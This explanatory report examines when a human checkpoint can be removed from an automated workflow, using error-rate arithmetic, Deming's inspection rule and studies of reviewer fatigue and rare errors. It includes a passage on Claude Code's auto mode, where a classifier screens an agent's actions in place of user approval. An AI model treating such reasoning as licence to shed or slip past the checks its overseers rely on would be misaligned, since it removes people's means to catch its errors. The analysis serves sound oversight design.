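# When to remove a human checkpoint from an automated workflow, and what evidence is needed

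## What is a human checkpoint, and what does removing one mean?

A human checkpoint is a point in an automated workflow where a person must approve, review or watch what the system does, before or while it acts. Examples include a doctor signing a prescription renewal prepared by software and a driver keeping a hand near the wheel of a self-steering car. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have had human checkpoints for decades, and AI systems now bring them into medicine, public administration and programming.

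*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical, ethical and legal reasons for keeping a person in the process. People can take over when a system fails, notice inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, and answer for the decision. Sometimes the law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems.

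Checkpoints also take up skilled people's time and delay correct work along with incorrect work, and the people at them may do the job badly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes add errors and biases of their own. A badly designed step can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. These failings are reasons to consider removing a checkpoint, but they do not justify removal on their own, because a weak checkpoint may be repairable, and even a weak one may be worth keeping where errors have serious consequences.

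### Kinds of checkpoint

Checkpoints differ in what the person sees and in what happens if the person does nothing.

Some checkpoints require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase of the state's pilot. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

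A second reading means that two people judge the same case. According to ecancer, this is standard practice in European breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The second reader adds safety only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes.

In a review of flagged exceptions, a person sees only the items that a rule or a model has picked out. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves the eligibility of the most routine visitor record applicants and sends every other file to an officer for that decision. This kind of review depends on the sorting as much as on the reviewing, because an item that should have been flagged skips the review if the tool treats it as routine.

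A person who monitors an automated workflow and can stop it is like the driver of a self-steering car. The system continues unless the person steps in, and it rarely needs correction.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a seminar talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws finer distinctions. She also lists examination of an output after somebody has contested it, and adds that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples. A workflow can also move from one kind of checkpoint to another. For example, a working group at the same seminar considered a remote overseer for a fleet of driverless vehicles who does not watch them continuously. The vehicles make time-critical decisions themselves and escalate critical situations to the overseer, who reviews these exceptions instead of watching the road as a safety driver would.

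### Kinds of removal

"Removing the human" can mean at least five different changes.

- Outright removal. The step goes and nothing takes its place. Claude Code has a setting that disables all permission prompts. Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations, yet 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
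- Removal for low-risk items only. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report on MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University points out, so the saved readings matter. Every woman's images still had a human reader.
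- Removal for favourable decisions only. Canada's immigration tools can approve but cannot refuse, or even recommend a refusal. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) states that officers make all refusals, and that their training covers the point that a file without automatic approval is not thereby a file to refuse. For some application types the department automates every approval decision. The mistakes that such a tool can make on its own are therefore wrong approvals.
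- Replacement by an automated check. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now examines each action in place of the user. It blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.
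- Replacement by an audit sample. Items take effect without review, and people afterwards check a random share of them for errors that got through. Utah's pilot has some of the parts. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes physician review of the AI system's output for the first 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly excerpts from a random sample of cases, together with the rates at which physicians agreed with the system. Excerpts become an audit only when somebody qualified judges each case and counts the errors. About three months after launch the pilot was still in its opening phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

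Most real removals are of the four kinds other than outright removal, and they leave a person with part of the work. A result for one kind does not carry over to another. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* separates three workflows for this reason. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the second, AI replaces one of the two readers, and another radiologist settles disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. In the third, the AI makes the initial reading alone. A good result for the AI as one of two readers would be weak evidence of how it performs when it makes the initial reading alone.

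### Measuring what a checkpoint does

Suppose 1,000 items reach a reviewer and ten are wrong. The reviewer stops six of the wrong items and 20 correct ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct items | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| All items | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

The error rate before review is the share of items that are wrong when they reach the checkpoint, here 1%. The catch rate is the share of those wrong items that the check stops, here six of the ten, or 60%. The other four are escaped errors, meaning wrong items that pass every check and take effect. The 20 correct items that the check stopped are false stops, meaning correct items that a check blocks, delays or changes for the worse. They are only about 2% of the correct items, but they outnumber the catches by more than three to one.

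Without the reviewer, escaped errors rise from four to ten, and the 20 correct items the reviewer would have stopped go through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an escaped error does compared with a false stop and the labour of a thousand reviews. It also depends heavily on the error rate before review, so a checkpoint can lose most of its value even if the reviewer works as well as before. If a better system produced one wrong item per 1,000 instead of ten, the same reviewer would prevent an average of 0.6 errors per 1,000 items and still cause about 20 false stops.

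Approval rates are a poor substitute for these measures. The reviewer in the table approves 97.4% of items and catches most of the errors. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but attentive users who rarely see a bad command would approve the same percentage. To tell the two apart, investigators need items whose correct answer they already know, such as seeded errors, which are errors placed in the workflow on purpose.

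When a workflow has several checks, it also helps to measure the added catch rate, which is the share of errors the human catches among those every other check misses. Suppose an automated check catches seven of the ten wrong items, including five of the six that the reviewer catches. The reviewer's catch rate is still 60%, but the added catch rate is one in three, because the reviewer catches one of the three errors the automated check misses. With the automated check in place, removing the reviewer raises the number of escaped errors from two to three.

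### Effective oversight

A catch rate means little without the number of false stops, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every error. Gaube and colleagues allow for this in a framework that grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in 2025. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The framework judges effectiveness by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" that arise from the system's operation.

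Oversight can meet this test in three increasingly demanding ways. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person recognises inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged, well enough that human and system together do better than either would separately. Synergy also requires reducing the risks that human intervention introduces. The reviewer in the table plainly detects errors, but synergy is harder to establish because the harm from 20 false stops counts against the benefit of six catches.

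The framework also separates layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report works in the real-time layer. A designer who watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy works in the systemic layer, and a hospital compliance officer who can order retraining works in the compliance layer. Removing a real-time checkpoint leaves the other layers in place, provided someone staffs them. Auditing a sample instead moves human effort from the real-time layer to the systemic one. An audit can prevent later errors of the same type, but it can't correct the one it found unless someone can still undo the action.

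### The performance case

A performance case is the argument, with evidence, that a workflow does at least as well without a given checkpoint as with it. It needs figures for the present workflow, the workflow without the checkpoint, and the workflow with a repaired checkpoint. The evaluation group at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measuring an AI system's performance with and without oversight, which would provide the first two. The repaired version is easy to leave out, but this can reverse the conclusion. If a redesign let the reviewer in the table catch nine errors, one error would escape, compared with four at present and ten after removal. Comparing only the existing checkpoint with no checkpoint would miss the best of these three options.

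*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that an overseer must meet, and checking each one is a way to find the fault in a checkpoint that needs repair. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access is knowing what to do and when. Self-control means being in charge of one's own conduct, which fatigue can undermine. Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly.

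The design of the task can affect these conditions. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases. The study recorded their experience but not what share of errors they caught, so it suggests that concentrating on borderline cases could improve oversight but doesn't prove it. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. Part of the gap may come from plans being more open to disagreement, but the same people may also review more carefully when the question is worth their attention.

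The claim in a performance case is often that the new workflow is no worse, and medicine has a standard design for testing such claims. In a non-inferiority study, researchers decide in advance the largest worsening they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. As *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains, they then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences that fits the data, and conclude non-inferiority only if the unfavourable end of that range stays within the margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a large difference. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* points out that a slightly worse result may be acceptable when the new option is cheaper or safer in other respects.

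MASAI used this design, with a margin of 20%. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard double reading (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just under 1.20, so the trial met its margin, but the data are compatible with a rate up to 18% higher.

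## When does a checkpoint cost more than it saves?

A checkpoint saves more than it costs when the errors it stops would have cost more than the reviews and false stops. Manufacturers faced the same question about inspecting parts long before AI. The best-known answer comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose methods shaped Japanese industry after the Second World War.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

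Suppose a factory buys parts and builds them into a product. Inspecting one part costs k1. If a defective part gets into the product, the factory has to take the product apart, repair it and test it again, which costs k2. If a share p of the parts is defective, leaving a part uninspected costs p × k2 on average. The cost of a replacement part is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deming therefore recommends inspecting every part if p is above k1/k2 and none if p is below it (*Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, 1989, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*).

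The rule is to inspect all parts or none because the choice is the same for each part. If inspecting one part saves money on average, so does inspecting the next, and a factory that inspects half its parts gets only half the saving.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. Only one or two in 10,000 were. Testing wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, which was nearly a tenth of the cost of making the set.

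SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the rule's assumptions. The calculation covers one type of part at a time, and replacements are available. The factory tests the finished product before it leaves, a defective part always makes that test fail, and a sound part never does. The rule also assumes that inspection finds every defect and that the defect rate is stable enough to predict from past records. Papadakis, an inspection specialist, compared the rule with several manufacturing cases and found that 100% inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of these cases, inspection stayed necessary indefinitely, although Deming had hoped that better processes would eventually make it unnecessary.

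When the inspector is a person reading documents, the least realistic assumption is that they catch every error. In Deming's example from the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500 on average. The break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions and the actual rate was about one in 1,000, so under the rule the bank should check every transaction. But Deming adds that a checker may find only half the errors. Each check then prevents an average loss of 25 cents, the same as its cost. His remedy was to have two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare their results.

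### Reviewers who make mistakes

A rule for human checkpoints has to account for the errors reviewers miss and the correct items they stop. Let p be the error rate before review, d the share of errors reviewers catch, and L the loss from one escaped error. Let c be the cost of reviewing one item (including waiting), f the share of correct items reviewers stop, and F the cost of one false stop.

Without the checkpoint, the expected loss per item is p·L. With it, that loss falls to p·(1 − d)·L, but the workflow pays c for every item and F for every false stop. The checkpoint is worth keeping if

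p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is what the checkpoint saves, and the right side is what it costs. For a perfect reviewer, d is 1 and f is 0, and the formula reduces to Deming's rule. L should include only the loss beyond the cost of correcting the error at the checkpoint, since someone still has to correct the errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose 0.5% of items are wrong, a review costs £4, and the reviewer stops 1% of correct items at a cost of £50 each. These false stops add about 50p per item, so the checkpoint costs about £4.50 per item.

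| Catch rate | Loss per escaped error | Saving per item | Cost per item | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £2,000 | £6.00 | £4.50 | Keep |
| 14% | £2,000 | £1.40 | £4.50 | Remove |
| 14% | £50,000 | £35.00 | £4.50 | Keep |

If the loss is £2,000, the reviewer has to catch about 45% of errors to break even. If the reviewer catches only 14%, the checkpoint saves money only if the loss exceeds about £6,400. A reviewer who misses most errors can therefore still be worth having in a workflow where the loss is large enough.

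Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, warned that calculations like these find the best choice only under existing conditions, which managers may be able to change. In one case, the cheapest way to reach the required reliability was to give each inspector 60 items a day. After improvements to supervision and physical conditions, the best workload trebled. If similar changes cut the cost of a review in the example from £4 to £1.33, the 14% reviewer would still lose money, costing £1.83 per item to save £1.40. If they also trebled the catch rate to 42%, the reviewer would save £4.20 for the same £1.83, a better return than the original 60% reviewer.

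The cost of a review includes delay to other work, which makes it easy to underestimate. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check AI drafts while other tasks wait. In the model, extra time on one draft lengthens the average wait, and a draft isn't worth reviewing if its risk of error is below a certain level. If delay added £2 to each review in the example, even a review by the 60% reviewer would cost £6.50 and save £6.00.

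Reviewers can also offset the benefit of the errors they catch by overturning correct outputs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates an environmental AI system that passes some of its decisions to a person. The system alone was right 92.7% of the time. A reviewer who was right on 90% of the cases they received lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one who was right on 95% raised it to 93.6%. The reviewer improved accuracy only by being right more often than the system on those cases, where the system was right about 93% of the time. Accuracy weights missed errors and false stops equally, so the break-even point would be different in a workflow where one is far worse than the other.

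The formula works best on groups of similar items, because an average across a mixed group can hide large differences. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents, but leaves out false stops. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because fields differ in how much an error costs and how well reviewers check them.

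Suppose that in the example a model can pick out the riskiest 10% of items, and that 4% of these are wrong, compared with about 0.11% of the rest. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and each missed error costs £2,000, a review saves an average of £48 on a risky item and £1.33 on a routine one, and costs about £4.50 either way. For 1,000 items, reviewing only the 100 riskiest gives a net gain of about £4,350, compared with about £1,500 for reviewing them all.

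The all-or-none result also assumes that a review is a single act requiring a fixed amount of work, but a real reviewer can check part of an item. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this option with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs, some containing a planted error. The model could look up the source figures, and nine lookups covered a whole brief. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved more work than it took once more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When the model knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched from none to nine when the error rate was near 4.5%.

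A single lookup, however, caught about a third of the errors. Lijo estimates that at a 5% error rate, one lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with either extreme, counting missed errors. The experiment involved one AI model and no people, but the same arithmetic would apply to a person whose first minute of checking finds more errors than the tenth.

### When an automated check also runs

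If an automated check also runs, the saving from the reviewer becomes p·m·a·L, where m is the share of errors the automated check misses and a is the share of those missed errors that the reviewer catches.

Suppose the automated check catches 70% of errors and the reviewer catches 60%. The reviewer's value then depends on how many errors they both miss.

| Overlap between the two checks | Added catch rate | Escaped errors per 100 | Saving per item, L = £2,000 | Saving per item, L = £50,000 |
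|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches everything the automated check misses | 100% | 0 | £3.00 | £75 |
| The two miss errors independently | 60% | 12 | £1.80 | £45 |
| They tend to miss the same errors | 33% | 20 | £1.00 | £25 |
| Reviewer catches nothing the automated check misses | 0% | 30 | £0 | £0 |

A second check adds little value if it misses the same errors as the first, even if each catches many errors on its own. In every row, the reviewer's own catch rate is 60% and the checkpoint still costs about £4.50 per item. With a £2,000 loss, the checkpoint costs more than it saves in all of these cases, although the same reviewer was worth keeping when no automated check ran. With a £50,000 loss, it saves more than it costs unless the added catch rate is below about 6%.

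There are good reasons to expect failures to overlap. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others and defeat even programs with different designs. The opposite is also possible. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* covers the case in which each version tends to succeed where the other fails, so the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent.

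Amoei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to doctors and language models, and propose that hospitals measure the overlap in errors on their own cases. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half the observed rate. The doctor is right in 80% of the cases that the model gets wrong, compared with about 90% under independence.

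Even the 80% is only potential, because the doctor has to stick to the right answer after seeing the model's wrong one. The doctor can also influence the model. In a sample of 58 cases from one randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. To measure an added catch rate, investigators need each party's verdict on the same items before either sees the other's, and then again in the real workflow.

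A human checkpoint is harder to justify when several automated checks are combined, because together they leave fewer errors for the human to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 seeded errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The study didn't measure false stops, which also accumulate as checks are added. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also reports only partial overlap among six AI reviewers of astrophysics papers. The highest correlation between any two was 0.54, where 1 would mean that they caught exactly the same errors.

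The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. This suggests that a person might still help by catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI models that check clinical notes, and contrasts it with a study of physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the seeded errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks. Still, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors could be a useful addition to an automated check that misses nearly all omissions, if omissions do serious harm.

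A person can add such catches only on items they review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases. With ordinary reviews as well, 25 did, because these could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. Reviewing only flagged items, as in the example of the riskiest 10%, saves money but misses the errors that reviewers would have found in the other items.

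### Rare losses and uncertain error rates

A firm's records can understate the average loss from an escaped error when disasters are rare. Suppose one escaped error in 10,000 costs £50 million and the rest cost £2,000 each. The average loss is then about £7,000, and the 14% reviewer saves about £4.90 per item, which is enough to justify the checkpoint. But if 0.5% of items are wrong, a £50 million error occurs on average only once in two million items. A firm with records of 100,000 items would probably never have seen one, so it would estimate the average loss at £2,000, which favours removing the checkpoint.

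The formula also treats one enormous loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total, which is wrong if the enormous loss would bankrupt the firm or kill someone. Lonkar addresses this by first setting a maximum rate for each kind of critical error, then comparing costs only among workflows that stay within every limit, so a low average cost can't make up for too many critical errors. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* reports that Deming made a similar exception, accepting that 100% inspection may be necessary in extreme situations, such as when safety is at risk. Some harms, such as violating a person's rights, don't belong in a cost formula.

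The error rate may also be uncertain. Because the saving is proportional to p, the right value to use is the average of the plausible rates, weighted by their probabilities, which can be much higher than the most likely rate. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of having an error rate of 0.1% and a 10% chance of having one of 4.1%. At 0.1%, the 60% reviewer saves only £1.20 per item and doesn't seem worth keeping. But the average rate is 0.5%, which makes the reviewer worth keeping until the true rate is known.

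Deming warned against dropping inspection out of ignorance. For suppliers whose quality swings unpredictably around the break-even rate, he recommended rules by Joyce Orsini. A factory inspects everything if a failure costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it tests 200 items from each batch and inspects the rest if it finds a defect. In the worked example, a £2,000 loss is 500 times the cost of a review, which would mean sampling, while a £50,000 loss would mean reviewing everything. The rules assume that inspectors find every defect, so they suit a careful audit better than a hurried approval step.

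Trusting a system too much also tends to cause greater losses than trusting it too little. In Lijo's mathematical model, when errors are common enough to justify checking, underestimating the error rate tenfold causes almost five times the loss of overestimating it tenfold. Lijo also told the AI reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Using the time values the experiment assigned to checks and errors, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

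Showing that errors are rare enough takes a lot of checking. By Lijo's rule of thumb, the number of items auditors need to check without finding an error is about three divided by the break-even error rate. For the 60% reviewer in the worked example, that rate is about 0.375%, so auditors would need to check about 800 items.

### Benefits outside the formula

The formula uses the same error rate with or without the checkpoint. But people who know that someone will review their work may take more care, and applicants may be less willing to submit false information, so removing the checkpoint could raise the error rate. In the worked example, removing the 14% reviewer saves about £3.10 per item after allowing for the extra escaped errors. That saving would disappear if the error rate rose from 0.5% to about 0.65%. Removing a checkpoint can also lower the error rate, because people may be careless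 when they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes.

Reviews can also reduce future errors, but only if someone records what went wrong and uses those records to improve the system. If a year of such improvements cut the error rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, the reduction would be worth £2 per item in a workflow with no checkpoint.

Regular reviewing may also keep people in practice, which matters if they will still have to judge the hard cases or take over when the system fails. But routine approvals may be poor practice for that work, and deliberate exercises on difficult cases may prepare people better for less money.

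Finally, a checkpoint can give early warning that a system or its inputs have changed. Even under "no inspection", Deming advised factories to keep examining some deliveries and to chart the results. SPC for Excel likewise recommends inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable. But a reviewer who misses most errors gives a weak warning. If the error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the catches of a reviewer who finds 14% of errors would rise only from 0.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 items, which could take months to notice in a small workflow. An audit that caught every error in a random seventh of the items would find about as many errors as that reviewer does by reading every item, but only after the errors had taken effect.

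## How reliable, consistent and quick are human reviewers?

Researchers have measured how many errors human reviewers catch, how often they disagree and how long other people wait for them. Most of the studies come from medicine, and the results vary widely by task. In the studies described here, reviewers judged each case without first seeing a machine's answer. People who see one first can also make other kinds of errors.

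### Fatigue

Research on tired reviewers began during the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to look for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay and missed more blips the longer they watched the screen. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had observers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional jumps of two steps at once. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

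Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later laboratory experiments have found it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Observers may detect fewer signals over time because they get worse at telling them from the background or more reluctant to report doubtful ones. The National Academies chapter attributes much of the decline seen in laboratory studies to reluctance, with a true loss of perception mainly in very demanding tasks. The 2025 review treats the question as open and adds a third explanation, that observers stop looking some of the time. The cause matters at a checkpoint because a reviewer who grows reluctant misses more errors but also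 stops less correct work.

The largest test outside the laboratory took place in English breast screening, where two people read every woman's mammograms in batches of about 35. If readers tire and both work through a batch in the same order, both will be tired when they reach the last mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested having the second reader work through the batch backwards. Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering almost 1.2 million women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

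The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women with opposite orders to four more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of five per 10,000, and the result rules out a gain that large. It is weaker evidence about fatigue itself, because a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which is about how long the laboratory decline takes to develop. At 30 of the centres the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

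Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed longer sessions from the same data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They followed readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most readers over two hours. They also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of a negative result, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The share of cancers that readers caught did not fall measurably. The share of women they wanted to recall for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference would amount to 28,400 recalls a year. The readers chose their own breaks, so the data can't show what would happen if they had to carry on when they wanted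 to stop.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which cancer detection fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or about 5%, over the first 100 cases. False recalls also fell, by ten per 1,000, which is 50 fewer for each additional cancer missed. A checkpoint with the same pattern could become more or less useful over a session, depending on how much worse a missed error is than a false stop.

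Two differences may explain why mammogram readers hold up better than radar operators. A mammogram stays visible until the reader has decided, while a radar blip disappears, and mammogram readers set their own pace. In another study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, the performance of 22 airport baggage screeners showed little sign of decline when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did decline at a high rate. Reviewing approval requests that arrive faster than a person can comfortably read them may therefore be more like radar monitoring. Data from programmers is needed to show whether catch rates fall over a long coding session.

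### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous evidence on decision fatigue, examined rulings by Israeli parole judges who took two food breaks a day. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

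But the cases were not heard in random order. In later interviews, lawyers, prison staff and a parole judge explained that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Some of the decline therefore occurred because more of the prisoners heard late in a session had no lawyer.

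Glöckner (2016) added a statistical objection in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will be short ones, which are mostly refusals. In Glöckner's simulation, favourable rulings declined over the session for this reason even though the simulated judges never tired, so the published figure probably overstates any effect of fatigue.

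The study also can't show whether the judges' accuracy changed, because it recorded only how often they granted parole, and nobody knows which prisoners should have received it. If the judges did become harsher late in the session, they may have made more mistakes or fewer. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to writers on AI and law using the "hungry judges" to argue for automated decisions, since the effect itself is doubtful. A performance case that relied on the effect would have the same weakness.

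### Rare errors

Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many people who missed rare targets had seen them but had already pressed the "no target" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and gave half of them a key to correct their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of tools when tools were common and 31% when they were rare. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that letting reviewers take back an approval for a few seconds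 before it takes effect would be a simple way to reduce misses in a fast approval step.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would make the same kind of mistake, because radiologists spend much longer on each image. An earlier laboratory study had also found that the rarity of disease did not significantly change radiologists' accuracy. But that study measured how well they could tell diseased cases from healthy ones, which can stay the same even if they become less willing to report doubtful cases.

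*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested hospital radiologists with the equivalent of seeded errors. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, and none reported noticing a planted case. About 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer during the study, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session. With cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%, and seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier were found by all six.

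The two readings also differed in setting, with one done as real work and the other as an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. But the study can't completely separate the two influences.

In a larger study, a higher catch rate came with many more false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old Swedish screening mammograms, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original readers had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. New readers given this set recalled 81% and 33%, respectively. The two groups were different people, and the new readers had no earlier images for comparison, so the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening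 may not explain the whole difference.

If eight in 1,000 women have cancer, readers performing at the original rates would find about five of the cancers and recall 16 healthy women. At the rates in the study, they would find between six and seven and recall about 325 healthy women. A test that contains many errors to catch can therefore make reviewers look much better at catching errors, and much worse at leaving correct items alone, than they are in daily work.

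Improving an automated system reduces the value of its checkpoint because there are fewer errors to catch. If reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the value falls further. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 50%. The reviewers used to stop 7 errors per 1,000 items and now stop 0.5, a fourteenfold drop.

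People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and several attempts to fix this have failed in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list some of them in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, including making people wait before they answer and filming them while they search. Filming improved detection overall, but people still missed targets more often when they were rare.

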